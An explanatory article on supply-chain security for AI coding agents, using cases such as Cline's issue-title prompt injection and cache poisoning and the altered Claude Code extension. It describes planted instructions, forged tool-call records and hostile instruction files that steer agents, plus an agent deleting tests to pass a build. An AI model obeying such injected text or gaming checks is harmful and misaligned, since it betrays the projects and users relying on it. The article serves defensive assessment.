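# Supply-Chain Security of AI Components in Software Development Tools

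## How software is built and where AI components sit in it

Software supply-chain security protects everything that goes into a program before it reaches its users: the source code, the outside code it relies on, the tools that build it, and the people and accounts authorized to change or release it. Those tools now include AI components, each consisting of a language model and the software that lets it act inside a development tool or pipeline. Some only complete the line a programmer is typing, while others edit whole projects, choose packages to install, review contributions from strangers, and run commands on the machines that build and release software. Assessing an AI component means asking whether somebody could influence, manipulate or compromise it, and what evidence would show that nobody has.

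*Software Supply Chain Security in DevSecOps CI/CD Pipelines* (2024), from the US standards institute NIST, describes the supply chain as steps that create, transform or check software artifacts. An artifact is anything a step takes in or puts out, such as a source file or a finished package. Each step also has an actor. In a build step, for example, a build server uses a compiler to turn source code into a binary that a machine can run. NIST says the actor may be non-human, such as the program that orchestrates builds. An AI agent also fits this definition, so the existing terms are a good starting point for describing its role.

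### One change on its way to the user

Suppose a programmer fixes a bug in a small open-source library that reads dates. She writes the fix on her own computer, which probably also holds passwords, access tokens and perhaps the keys she signs releases with. NIST considers such workstations too exposed to trust as part of the build process, and says that mature projects accept code only once reviews and scanners are in place.

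When the fix works on her machine, she records it as a commit and sends it to the repository, the shared store of the project's files and their history. If she cannot change the main version directly, she opens a pull request, a proposal that shows her edits line by line (a diff) and lets others comment. A maintainer, someone with authority to accept changes and usually to publish releases, reads the diff and merges it. This step depends on trusting people, and insiders can abuse that trust. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification, illustrates the stages of this process with real attacks. Its example for the authoring and review stage is SushiSwap, where a contractor with repository access pushed a commit that redirected cryptocurrency to the contractor.

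Merging code triggers the continuous integration and continuous delivery (CI/CD) pipeline, which automatically tests, builds and releases the software. The code-hosting site GitHub runs these pipelines through its GitHub Actions service. Workflow files in the repository specify which events start which jobs, and a runner, usually a temporary machine, carries out the jobs. The runner needs credentials, including a token for writing to the repository and often keys to cloud accounts. Anyone who can run a command on the runner may be able to read these credentials.

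The finished package goes to a registry, a public server from which other programmers' tools download code, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. A maintainer or the pipeline uses a publishing credential to upload a new version, so anyone who steals the credential can publish too. In a similar attack on Codecov, a maker of testing tools, SLSA records that an attacker used leaked credentials to place a malicious file in the storage from which users downloaded directly, without needing to change the source code. Provenance, a verifiable record of where, from what and by which process an artifact was built, is meant to expose files that did not come from the expected source and build process.

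Applications get the date library from the registry as a dependency, which is outside code that a program needs in order to work. Dependencies have dependencies of their own, so an application's developers may never have heard of the library that reads its dates. Each dependency has a supply chain with the same weak points. SLSA cites the event-stream attack, in which an attacker who controlled an innocuous dependency published a malicious version of it with no corresponding change to the source.

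Many projects let their package manager accept any new release within a range of versions, and many finished programs update themselves. A bug fix can spread this way without anyone deciding to install it, and so can a malicious release. Pinning a dependency to one exact version or content hash prevents it from updating automatically, but security fixes then also have to wait until someone changes the pin.

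### Why attackers choose the supplier

NIST gives two reasons why attackers target software suppliers. A well-guarded organisation accepts software from suppliers it trusts, whose defences may be weaker than its own. A supplier also serves many customers, so a single break-in quickly does widespread damage. NIST divides the attack into three stages: the attacker compromises an artifact, a step or an actor in the supply chain; the tampered product passes down the chain; and the attacker exploits the targets that took it in.

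The SolarWinds attack followed this course. Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service breached the Texas company SolarWinds and placed a backdoor, hidden code that gave it remote access, in genuine 2020 updates of the network-management product Orion. SolarWinds distributed the updates to its customers, and the attackers chose which of them were worth pursuing. GAO's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a report by the US Congress's audit office, gives the company's estimate that nearly 18,000 customers could have received a tampered update and that the attackers compromised fewer than 100, with nine federal agencies among the victims.

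The attack on XZ Utils, a compression library that many Linux systems include, relied on manipulating its unpaid maintainer, Lasse Collin. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) describes how an account named "Jia Tan" made useful contributions for more than two years, while other accounts, probably fakes, pressed Collin to hand over control. Jia Tan gained maintainer rights and, in February and March 2024, published two releases containing a backdoor into the remote-login service of several Linux distributions. The developer Andres Freund reported the backdoor on 28 March, when it had got as far as the distributions' development and beta versions.

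In *xz backdoor*, Collin, writing as Larhzu, states that Jia Tan created and signed both release archives. Checking the signatures therefore did not help users, because the attacker was a maintainer and had signed with a maintainer's key.

An AI component has two roles in the software supply chain. It is a product with its own suppliers, and an attacker might reach it through any of them. Once a team has installed it, it also acts within the team's own supply chain, with rights over code that other people will run.

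### The parts of an AI component and who controls them

*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026), a survey that draws on 142 studies, describes coding agents by the job each part does. (Vibe coding is programming by plain-language request, with an AI system writing much of the code.) For an agent that reviews each pull request a project receives, for example, an assessor also has to know who controls each part, since anyone who controls a part could change how the agent behaves.

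The model is the central part of an AI component. Its weights, the numbers set during training, determine what text it produces from the text it is given. The provider trains the model and, if it also hosts it, can replace it. The project using the model usually only selects its name from a list. A team that downloads open weights and runs them itself controls which version it uses, but still has to rely on the provider's account of how the model was trained.

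A model on its own only produces text. The harness, the ordinary program around it, builds its prompt, runs its tool calls and enforces permissions. If the model's output contains a request to run the project's tests, the harness checks whether its settings allow that, runs them, and puts the result into the next prompt. This loop may repeat many times in one task. The vendor writes the harness, and the project chooses its version and settings. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agents in live CI/CD pipelines, distinguishes model failures from harness failures. Whether the agent refuses a planted instruction in a pull request's description depends on the model, while the harness controls whether a file is loaded as authoritative guidance. This distinction determines who can repair a fault, because retraining the model won't fix a harness that loads the wrong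 file as guidance.

An instruction file is a text file in the repository, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that the harness loads as guidance for the model. It might specify the project's coding style or list folders to skip during review. In a pipeline, the runner often checks out the proposed version of the project, including any files the contributor has added or changed, so the maintainers may not control the instruction file that the model reads. In the workflows that Isbarov and colleagues tested, a contributor could write the guidance for the model reviewing their own pull request.

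Tools let the model do more than generate text. The vendor builds some into the harness, such as those for reading files, searching and running shell commands, and third parties supply others as add-ons. An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard released in November 2024. A skill is an installable add-on made of written instructions and often scripts. The team chooses which add-ons to install, but their authors control the contents, and the operator of a remote server can change its responses at any time.

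A hosted model runs on the provider's machines or those of a cloud company, while the harness may run on a laptop, on a CI/CD runner or in the vendor's cloud. Prompts carry the project's source code from the harness to the hosting service. The hosting service controls which model actually answers a request, and the customer sees only the reply.

Credentials determine what these components can affect. The project grants the credentials, and the harness or the runner holds them. In the pipelines that Isbarov and colleagues describe, the agent has a GitHub token for the repository, can post comments that every contributor sees, and can run shell commands on the runner. Some configurations also let it start other workflows. A model that isn't malicious can still cause harm if it makes a bad decision while using a token with broad permissions.

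The component also takes in text as it works, and this text has no single owner. The harness assembles a context window, the block of text the model reads at one time, from source files, bug reports, error messages, web pages and sometimes notes saved from earlier sessions. Many people write this material, some of whom have no connection to the project.

Jha and colleagues identify five trust boundaries across which data or authority passes: between human and agent, agent and model, agent and tool, local machine and cloud, and agent and the wider ecosystem of packages and plugins. A single task can cross most of them. An agent fetches a package's documentation, the harness puts it in the prompt, the model answers with an installation command, and the harness runs that command on a machine that holds cloud keys. Any problem in the documentation can pass through this whole chain because each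 interface accepts the previous one's output without checking it, and inspecting each part separately would miss this.

### Where the components stand on the route

Code completion comes at the start, in the editor. Tools such as TabNine and GitHub Copilot suggest lines or whole functions, and the programmer of the date library would accept or ignore each suggestion. Editor and terminal agents work at the same stage but do more. Cursor edits multiple files across a project, and Claude Code and Codex can also run the project's tests and install packages. Some agents, such as Devin, open their own pull requests.

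In the repository, teams use agents to triage issues, which means sorting, labelling and sometimes answering bug reports and requests. On a public project, practically anyone with an account can file an issue, so almost any outsider can write text that the triage agent will read. The next step is pull-request review, where the agent comments on a proposed change and may recommend accepting it. An attacker can therefore gain something just by getting the agent to overlook a flaw.

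Even before language models, updaters such as GitHub's Dependabot automated dependency updates, following fixed rules to open a pull request when a new version of a package appears. Coding agents now change dependencies too, often in the middle of another task, because the model plans to use a library the project does not yet have. The model's output then determines which package is chosen, and that choice can take effect on the developer's machine well before the change reaches the pipeline.

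### How much the component may do alone

The same agent can be fairly harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. Jha and colleagues describe this difference with six autonomy levels, defined by what the agent may do without permission and what a person must still approve.

| Level | What the agent does | What a person still approves | How far its actions reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, autocomplete | Suggests the next words or lines in the open file | Every suggestion, before it enters the file | The line in progress |
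| L1, guided generation | Writes fragments of code on request | Whether to copy each fragment into the project | The adopted fragment |
| L2, multi-file editing | Reads the repository and proposes edits to several files | Each set of edits, as a diff | The repository, after acceptance |
| L3, tool-using agent | Runs commands and tests, installs packages, calls outside tools | Single commands or risky steps, while supervising the session | The developer's machine, the build server, connected services |
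| L4, autonomous agent | Plans, writes, tests and submits changes | The finished result, such as a pull request or a deployed application | Shared infrastructure and production systems |
| L5, self-directed agent | Starts maintenance and improvement work on its own | The policies that govern it, and exceptions | Whatever the policy allows |

The survey identifies L3 and L4 as the levels where security changes. Up to L2, the agent's output is a proposal that has no effect until a person accepts it. At L3, the output takes effect directly, so if the agent installs a malicious package, the package's setup script can run with the developer's rights before anyone reviews the code.

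At L4, a person no longer approves each of the agent's steps and only checks the result. A pull request shows which files changed, but not whether the agent sent an access token to an outside server while it was working. If it did, rejecting the pull request is too late to prevent the leak.

Jha and colleagues stress that the levels describe how a product is used, not the product itself. One coding agent may work at L2 for a developer who approves each change, and at L4 when it runs unattended in the cloud. An assessor therefore needs to know more than that a team uses Claude Code. The scale also combines human approval and the agent's reach into one number, though in practice the two can vary separately. An unattended agent with a read-only token may be a smaller worry than a supervised one on a laptop with many production keys. Elsewhere in the survey, the same researchers treat operational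 authority and autonomy as separate dimensions, and an assessment is more useful if it records both.

In the setting that Isbarov and colleagues study, a qualifying outside contribution starts a fully automated review agent without a maintainer approving the run. This is close to L4 by the approval criterion, although the agent's only task is to comment on a change.

Agents of this kind are common. In September 2026, a GitHub code search by Isbarov and colleagues returned roughly 30,300 workflow files that reference Anthropic's Claude Code Action, 2,200 that reference OpenAI's Codex Action and 1,600 that reference Google's Gemini CLI Action. All three are ready-made packages for running the provider's agent inside GitHub Actions. One repository may hold several of these files, and a reference does not prove that the workflow still runs or that outsiders can start it. The counts also exclude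 agents on developers' own machines and in private repositories. They are enough to show that the practice has spread to thousands of public repositories, but they are little help in estimating what share of the world's software passes through an agent.

### Code, weights and text

A linter is a conventional tool in the same pipeline that scans source code for common mistakes. It also reads files from strangers, and an attacker may find a bug in how it reads them. But its rules are written in code that an engineer can inspect, and the same version with the same settings normally gives the same result for the same file.

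An AI component's behaviour depends on the harness's code, the model's weights and the text in the context window at run time. Engineers cannot read the weights as a set of rules. In the context window, instructions and the material the model is examining arrive in one stream. Prompt injection exploits this by placing text in that material so that the model treats it as an instruction.

Experiments by Isbarov and colleagues show that an AI reviewer's verdict can depend on both its model and its instruction files. Two attacks through a planted instruction file succeeded against OpenAI's Codex reviewer when it used GPT-5, but failed when it used GPT-5.4. In another pair of runs, a Claude reviewer pointed out a flawed security check in a proposed change, but passed over the same flaw when the change included an instruction file with directions to leave such checks to a separate team. A project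 that pins the harness to an exact version can therefore still get a different verdict on the same code if the provider replaces the model or somebody edits an instruction file.

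## The difference between influence, manipulation and compromise

The same change in an AI reviewer's verdict can come from an updated model, a maintainer's new style guide or a sentence that a stranger planted in a bug report. Only the planted sentence suggests an attack, and each cause needs a different fix.

Influence is any effect an input has on an AI component's output, with or without an attacker. Most influence is wanted, since an AI code reviewer would be useless if the code under review didn't affect its output. Some is unwanted but not malicious, as when a model keeps choosing an outdated package because its training data is old.

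Manipulation is a form of influence in which an adversary uses a channel that the component reads as part of its job, while the component's code and weights stay intact. For example, an adversary can manipulate a triage agent by writing an issue, because the agent has to read issues.

Compromise is an adversary's control of a component's credentials, or a change to the component itself that serves an adversary against the people who rely on it. The change may be in the code, the configuration, the weights or the serving (the machines and software that answer requests to the model). Ordinary updates to these parts are not compromise.

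Text that addresses an AI agent is not proof of manipulation. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) searched about 143 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for text that GitHub hides from human readers but agents receive in full. It confirmed 2,281 cases of hidden text for AI agents, of which only 43 were attacks. In about two thirds of the cases, projects used the hidden text to coordinate their own agents. Another 374 cases adjusted settings such as the language and tone of a team's AI reviewer, and 345 restricted agents, for example by keeping them out of the human-only parts of a pull request.

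Nakibly and Babo classify these texts by their victim, counting a text as an attack if it is meant to turn somebody else's agent against its own user or project, no matter who wrote it. A project that tells its own triage agent to skip an issue is configuring it, but an outsider who tells that agent to skip a security check is attacking it. An assessor therefore has to find out who wrote the text and whose agent reads it. The count also excludes visible attacks, such as an instruction in an issue title.

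Manipulation can work without an instruction. NIST's *Technical Blog* uses the term "agent hijacking" for attacks in which somebody inserts malicious instructions into data that an agent may read, causing it to take harmful actions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes an attack that relies on false data instead. The attacker submits a pull request containing a forged record of tool calls, in a format resembling the harness's own. The model treats the record as real and merges the change without reviewing the code. It is still doing the task its user set, so an assessor who looks only for suspicious instructions could miss the attack.

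### The Cline incident of February 2026

Cline is an open-source AI coding tool, available as an editor extension and as a command-line program, the Cline CLI. On 21 December 2025 its maintainers added a GitHub Actions workflow in which Anthropic's model Claude read and answered new issues. Rizwan's *Post-mortem* (2026) is Cline's own account of what followed. Any GitHub user could start the agent by opening an issue. The agent could run shell commands, but its GitHub permissions only let it read the repository and write to issues, not push code.

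In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan (adnanthekhan, 2026) worked out how an outsider could get from there to Cline's publishing credentials. The workflow copied the title of each issue into the prompt. Khan wrote a title, disguised as an error message, instructing the model to install a helper package before continuing. The package's address appeared to belong to Cline's repository, but it could lead to a fork, an outsider's copy of the project. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) attributes this to how GitHub stores forks, which makes their commits reachable through the original project's address.

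Manipulation becomes compromise when the package's setup script starts, which happens automatically during installation. Until then, the attacker has only supplied text that the agent reads as part of its job, and the model can still decline to act on it. Once the script starts, the attacker's program is running on the same machine as the agent and can read the agent's key to Anthropic's service. Even a more cautious model could no longer stop it. The weights and the harness may be unchanged, but control of a credential is enough for compromise.

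The triage workflow did not hold the publishing credentials, so an attacker would also need to poison the cache. GitHub Actions caches files, such as downloaded dependencies, so that later runs need not fetch them again. Any workflow on a repository's default branch can read this cache and add to it, even one with few other permissions. Cline's triage workflow could not overwrite or delete existing entries, but since November 2025, GitHub has removed the least recently used entries as soon as the cache exceeds 10 GB. An attacker could fill the cache with junk until GitHub removed the genuine dependencies, and then store tampered files under the same names. Cline's nightly release workflow would load those files and run the attacker's code, which could then access the publishing credentials.

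The credentials for nightly releases gave the same access as those for ordinary releases. The VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, the two stores for Cline's editor extension, tie a token to the publisher rather than to a single extension. On npm, the nightly and regular versions of the CLI belonged to the same package. The compromise could therefore spread from the triage agent to the release pipeline, and from there to a second AI component, the copy of Cline on each user's machine.

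Khan tested only the beginning of this chain. He ran the injection in a copy of Cline's repository with his own API key, and Claude installed the package in every attempt, though he doesn't say how many he made. He reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January 2026, sent several reminders, and published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the vulnerable workflow within 30 minutes.

On 17 February, somebody published cline 2.3.0 to npm without authorization. Rizwan establishes that the publisher used an exposed token that was still active because Cline's staff had deleted the wrong one when they tried to revoke it on 9 February. The Cline program was byte-for-byte identical to the one in version 2.2.3. The only changes were in package.json, the file that describes the package, which had a new version number and an added script that installed OpenClaw, an unrelated open-source AI agent.

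How the publisher obtained the token is less certain. Rizwan treats Khan's finding as the underlying vulnerability, but says only that an attacker could use the route through the issue title and the cache.

Outside evidence fills part of this gap. Khan noticed failures in Cline's nightly release runs between 31 January and 3 February that matched the traces of Cacheract, his own public cache-poisoning tool. He could not tell how the intruder had got in. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, then searched an archive of public GitHub events and recovered a deleted issue from Cline's real repository. An account named glthub-actions, with a lowercase L in place of the first i, had opened the issue on 28 January, and its title contained an instruction much like Khan's. This was twelve days before Khan published, but his test repository had been public, and Bargury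 concludes that the intruder found the method there. Khan denies that the account was his.

A hostile issue came first, the cache failures began three days later, and the unauthorized release used a credential that the nightly workflow could have exposed. If the thief used the triage workflow, the theft must have happened before Cline removed that workflow on 9 February, at least eight days before the release. None of this directly shows that the triage agent acted on the issue title, although The Hacker News (2026) states that Khan's route "is exactly what happened". Khan's route is the likeliest explanation, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence about the release itself.

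### How much damage the release did

OSV's advisory *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) puts the exposure window at about eight hours, from 3:26 to 11:30 a.m. Pacific time, and rates the severity as low. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports roughly 4,000 downloads. That is close to the package's normal traffic, since *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* (Plate, 2026) gives 418,545 downloads for the 30 days up to the release, or about 4,650 per eight hours on average. Download counts include repeat installations and automated builds, so they do not show how many people received the package.

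Plate, a researcher at the security company Endor Labs, judges the impact low because OpenClaw is not malicious and the installation did not start its Gateway, the service that keeps it running in the background. He thinks the attack was more like a prank. Likhith, writing for the security company StepSecurity, calls OpenClaw a particularly dangerous payload because it can run commands, may have access to credentials, and survives a reboot. Much of that danger depends on the Gateway running. If Plate is right that the installation did not start it, his lower estimate of the actual damage is more convincing.

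Bargury objects to the low rating and considers the breach as serious as any. The two sides are partly rating different things. Users suffered little harm, but whoever held the token could have put malware in the same release. Rizwan also calls the impact on users low but treats the loss of publishing credentials as serious. The harm stayed small mainly because whoever published the release chose a harmless package, a choice Cline's defences did not influence.

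### Cases at the boundary

Suppose a maintainer merges a hostile instruction file, perhaps because it looks like advice on coding style. Before the merge, the file is part of a stranger's proposal, though the harness may already load it as guidance, as in the workflows Isbarov and colleagues tested. At this stage, the attack is better described as manipulation than as compromise, because the project's own configuration is intact and closing the proposal normally ends the attack, even though the agent's configuration is arguably already altered for that run.

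After the merge, the instruction file guides the agent in later runs too, including its reviews of honest contributors' work. This is a compromise because the component's configuration has changed in the adversary's favour, even though nobody broke in and a maintainer approved the change, as a maintainer also did with the malicious xz releases. If the maintainer had merged the same text into a README that the agent reads as content rather than as instructions, it would still be manipulation. The model might follow the text in either case, but the repair would differ. A hostile instruction file is a fault in the agent's guidance itself, whereas removing the README text would not explain why the agent treats project documents as instructions.

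A poisoned web page can lead to either manipulation or compromise. If an agent opens the page during a task and follows what an adversary wrote there, the agent has been manipulated. If a provider collects the page for training and the model learns the behaviour the adversary wanted, the model's weights are compromised, and deleting the page will not repair them. In both situations, a page that is wrong but has no adversary behind it is ordinary influence.

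NIST has classified data poisoning in two ways. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) groups data poisoning with prompt injection as an adversarial attack, and lists models with intentionally placed backdoors separately. NIST's web summary of the same notice gives poisoned models as an example of insecure models. The notice groups risks by what the attacker does, while the summary groups them by the model's condition afterwards. An assessor usually examines a model long after its training, so the summary's grouping is more practical.

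An agent may also do harm that nobody asked for, such as deleting a test because that is the quickest way to make the build pass. NIST's notice has a category for uncompromised models whose behaviour threatens security, including through specification gaming, in which a model satisfies the wording of a goal while defeating its purpose. Such harm is not manipulation, because there is no adversary, and it is not compromise if the component is as its makers released it. The term "influence" fits only loosely, because the task and the surroundings shape everything an agent does. A component may therefore be unsafe to run even when manipulation and compromise have been ruled out.

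The classification also depends on whose component is being assessed. LMG Security (2026) describes an attack in which an AI agent sought out an automated target and the agent's code ran on 53 of GitHub's build machines. The people running those machines were dealing with an adversary, whether or not a person had directed the agent.

### What evidence each failure leaves

A team can end a manipulation by closing the channel or taking away the agent's tools, as Cline did within half an hour. A compromise takes longer to end, because the team has to find everything the attacker could have changed or copied. Cline's staff deleted the wrong token, then checked npm's management page, which showed no active tokens but did not list the exposed one. On 10 February, Khan received an anonymous email from someone claiming to hold working npm and OpenVSX credentials. He warned Cline, which replied the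 next day that it had revoked every token. Cline discovered its mistake only after the unauthorized release.

The evidence of manipulation is in the text the model read and the log of what it did next. An adversary may be able to remove that text. Bargury found that the account behind the hostile Cline issue closed it after about five minutes and changed its title to "user error". He could recover the original only because GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity, had captured it. An assessor cannot count on the archive. Nakibly and Babo estimate that in August 2026 it held roughly 2% of the issue volume they had collected directly from GitHub. Teams that want this evidence need to keep their own records of their agents' raw inputs and tool calls.

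Innocent influence may leave no suspicious text, but an assessor can look for it by running the component repeatedly with and without the suspected input and comparing the results.

The altered Cline package left clearer traces, and StepSecurity's monitoring system flagged it 14 minutes after publication. Likhith explains that earlier releases came from GitHub Actions with provenance attestations, while version 2.3.0 came from an ordinary user account and had none. Checking the registry signature or the hash of the main program file would not have revealed the change. The registry data that Plate reproduces include a signature for the unauthorized version, as for a genuine one, and the file's hash would have matched the previous release.

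An integrity check tests whether files still match a trusted version. It can detect a compromise only if a file has changed and the assessor has a clean version for comparison.

| Event | Failure | Would checking the component's files reveal it? | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile issue title | Manipulation | No, the files are unchanged | The raw prompt and the log of tool calls |
| Poisoned build cache | Compromise of the release pipeline | Not from the repository, whose files are unchanged | Cache entries and build logs |
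| Stolen publishing token | Compromise through credentials | No, unless somebody uses it to change a file | Records of token use and of who published each version |
| Altered package | Compromise of code or configuration | Yes, if the check covers every file | Differences from the last version, the publisher and the attestation |
| Merged hostile instruction file | Compromise of configuration | Only against a version from before the merge | The file's history and the review that approved it |
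| Poisoned training data | Compromise of weights | No, if the original release is already poisoned | Training records and the model's behaviour |
| Secretly substituted hosted model | Compromise of serving | No, the customer has no model file to check | The model's replies and the host's records |

Provenance attestations have a similar limit. If the attacker had tampered with Cline inside the nightly workflow and let that workflow publish the result, the package could have carried a genuine attestation naming the authorized workflow and source commit. Cline now publishes to npm only through GitHub Actions, with provenance attestations. It has also stopped using the shared cache in workflows that handle publishing credentials, which closes a route for tampering that an attestation alone would not reveal.

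## Checking where a tool came from and whether it was altered

Unlike earlier releases, the unauthorized Cline release had no provenance attestation. An installer that required one would have rejected the package, but npm's installer does not require one by default. Such a check protects users only if some program acts on a mismatch, and only against attackers who cannot also change the reference value. An attack on users of Anthropic's coding agent in October 2026 shows why both conditions matter.

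### The altered Claude Code extension

Claude Code is available as an extension for editors built on the code of Microsoft's VS Code, including Cursor, which has its own extension marketplace. Rojas (2026), in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*, quotes Cursor's statement that the marketplace offered a malicious version of the extension on 29 October from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time. Cursor's *Security notice* at first named only version 2.1.313, and the company later added 2.1.312, so a team that searched its machines on the first day could have missed some infected ones. Radar Digital's *Cursor reveals origin of the attack on the Claude Code extension* (2026) explains that the figure of 5,000 affected users is an upper limit because it counts everyone who requested a version held in the compromised cache, whether or not the malware ran.

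The attackers put their code at the start of the extension's main file and left the rest looking normal. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* reports that the security company Phorion found that the code ran as soon as the editor loaded the file. It authorized the attackers' key for SSH, the standard remote-login service, and opened a tunnel to their server. It also sent them the names, but not the values, of up to 40 settings that looked like credentials. Cursor says the attackers could not have logged in to most Mac and Windows machines, because enabling SSH requires administrator rights that the extension lacked.

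Early reports differed on which marketplace had carried the malicious version. Microsoft restricts its extension store to its own products, so Cursor and similar editors rely on Open VSX, a public registry run by the Eclipse Foundation. Phorion reported finding the package on Open VSX, but Ax Sharma of Manifold Security disputed this.

Cursor says in its notice that the incident occurred in its own marketplace. In a later update quoted by Rojas, the company says the attacker put the copies "directly on the cache used to serve the Cursor VS Code extension marketplace". According to Radar Digital, the attacker did not alter Open VSX or Anthropic's official distribution. Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026) reports that Microsoft found no malicious copies in its own store or on npm. Cursor's account of where the incident occurred is credible because the company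 had little to gain by taking the blame for a fault in somebody else's registry. Phorion may have been misled because Cursor's marketplace gets its extensions from Open VSX.

In March 2026, the Eclipse Foundation's *Open VSX Registry surpasses 300 million monthly downloads* (2026) announced that the registry had begun checking uploads for imitated names, exposed credentials and known malicious patterns before publishing them. The attackers bypassed these checks by writing to a cache downstream of the registry.

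Cursor traces the attack to an access key it had given to Fireworks AI, a company that runs and trains models for others. The key gave read-only access to old coding-agent sessions that Cursor shared with Fireworks for training, and some of those sessions still contained credentials. The attackers used these to enter Cursor's business tools, where they obtained more credentials, including one that let them write to the marketplace cache. TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato* reports that Cursor detected the intrusion and revoked the Fireworks key, but the attackers already held the marketplace credential, and the attack ended with altered software.

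Users got no warning from the extension's name. Sharma said, "Checking the publisher name doesn't help when the publisher is real." A name can also mislead users when there is no real publisher. The Hacker News' *VS Code Forks Recommend Missing Extensions, Creating Supply Chain Risk* (2026) describes how Cursor and other editors recommended extensions that existed in Microsoft's store but not on Open VSX, where anyone could claim the names. The security company Koi claimed several of these names to keep attackers out, and one of its empty placeholders was still installed at least 500 times. Pluto Security later identified 150 such squatted names, according to TechRepublic's *77 Counterfeit Open VSX Extensions Collected Developer and CI/CD Data*.

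### What a hash and a signature prove

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and even a tiny change to the file gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that matches a given SHA-256 hash. Trying files at random would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts, far more than any computer could make.

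A matching hash proves that a file is identical to the one used to compute the trusted hash. The code inserted into the Claude Code extension would have changed its hash, so a developer with Anthropic's own hash for that version could have noticed the change. A hash displayed in Cursor's marketplace would have been weaker evidence, because an attacker who can replace a file there may also be able to replace its hash.

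Creating two files with the same hash is much easier than creating a file that matches the hash of an existing one. With SHA-256 it still takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, which is impractical, but researchers did it in 2017 with SHA-1, an older hash function. An attacker who can do this could show reviewers a harmless file and later replace it with a malicious one that has the same hash. Git, which most projects use to record their history, still identifies commits by SHA-1 by default, though current versions detect the known form of the attack.

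A digital signature links a file to a key. The signer has a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. The signing program combines the private key with the file's hash to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check it. A valid signature proves that someone who controlled the private key signed exactly this file, but that person may not be the key's owner and may not be honest. The malicious xz releases, for example, carried valid signatures from a dishonest maintainer.

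An assessor should also find out whose key made a signature. A registry may sign every package it accepts, as npm does. Its signature shows that the package came through the registry unchanged but doesn't identify who wrote it, so the unauthorized Cline release had a registry signature like any other. If Cursor's editor had required a signature from Anthropic, the attackers would have needed Anthropic's signing key as well as Cursor's marketplace credential.

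A genuine signature covers only the files that the signer included, so checking a program's signature is not enough if nobody checks what the program loads. Clubic's *De faux plugins pour Claude Code volent des mots de passe* describes fake Claude Code plugins that contained a renamed copy of the updater for the text editor Notepad++. The updater was authentic and correctly signed, but it loaded an unsigned, malicious library from the same folder.

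### Pins, and agents that ignored them

Pinning a tool to a hash of its contents protects against later changes better than pinning it to a version number, because whoever controls the server can put different contents behind the same version number. In March 2025, attackers took over tj-actions/changed-files, a helper that more than 20,000 repositories used in their GitHub workflows, and moved its version tags to a malicious commit. Workflows that referred to a tag ran the malicious code at their next build, while those that used the full hash of an earlier commit kept running the earlier code.

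The Claude Code extension illustrates the same difference. A developer who had pinned it to an older release would not have received the automatic update. Pinning it to 2.1.313 by number alone would have let in the altered copy, but adding the hash of a genuine copy would have blocked it, if the editor checked the download against that hash.

Plugin4Shell, a weakness that became public in September 2026, showed that this last condition can fail. Users had pinned code for their coding agents to a specific commit, but the agents never verified that the code they loaded matched it, so an attacker did not need to break the hash function. A reviewer who saw the pin in the configuration would have taken it as evidence of protection.

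An assessor can test for this weakness without waiting for a vendor's statement. In an isolated copy of the setup, the assessor changes one harmless character in the plugin's files, leaves the pin unchanged, and starts the agent. If the agent loads the changed plugin without an error, the pin gives no protection. The test should cover updates and restarts as well as the first installation, because different parts of the harness may load the files each time.

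A pin does not cover a script that the package downloads when it first runs, unless the package checks that script too. With a remote MCP server, the customer has no file to hash. For ordinary packages, a lockfile is better than a single pin because it records the exact version and hash of every dependency, including indirect ones.

Because pinning also delays security fixes, a compromise is to accept updates only after they have been public for some time, which package managers such as pnpm can enforce. A one-day wait would have avoided both the Cline release and the altered Claude Code extension. It would not have stopped the xz backdoor, which went unnoticed for more than a month. Even if every developer waits, automated scanners can still find many malicious packages, because they don't need to run them on a developer's machine.

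### Signing and publishing without permanent keys

A maker who signs with a permanent private key has to protect it for years, and publishing tokens create the same problem. In 2025, the security company Wiz found extensions whose developers had accidentally exposed their tokens in public repositories. The Hacker News' *Eclipse Foundation Revokes Leaked Open VSX Tokens Following Wiz Discovery* (2025) reports that Open VSX responded by revoking the leaked tokens and shortening the lifetime of all others.

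Sigstore, an open-source signing service, replaces the permanent key with a certificate that lasts about ten minutes. When a pipeline signs a package, the process is as follows:

1. The signing program creates a new pair of keys and holds the private one in memory.
2. It obtains an identity token. GitHub, for example, issues a token that names the repository and workflow in which the program is running.
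3. Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, checks the token and issues a short-lived certificate that links the public key to this identity.
4. The program signs the package and discards the private key.
5. It enters the signature in Rekor, a public log designed so that nobody can alter or remove an old entry without detection.

Users may check the signature years after the certificate has expired. Their software confirms that the signature matches the package, that Fulcio issued the certificate, and that the signing took place while the certificate was valid. It must then compare the identity in the certificate with the one the user expects. Anyone with a suitable account can get a valid Sigstore signature, so without this comparison the check shows only that somebody signed the package. The expected identity must also come from a source the attacker does not control. If Cursor's editor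 had read the expected identity from the marketplace cache, the attackers could have replaced it with their own.

Unlike an ordinary signature, the log lets a company search for signatures made in its name and discover one that it never made. This helps only if someone monitors the log, and usually only after the signing has happened.

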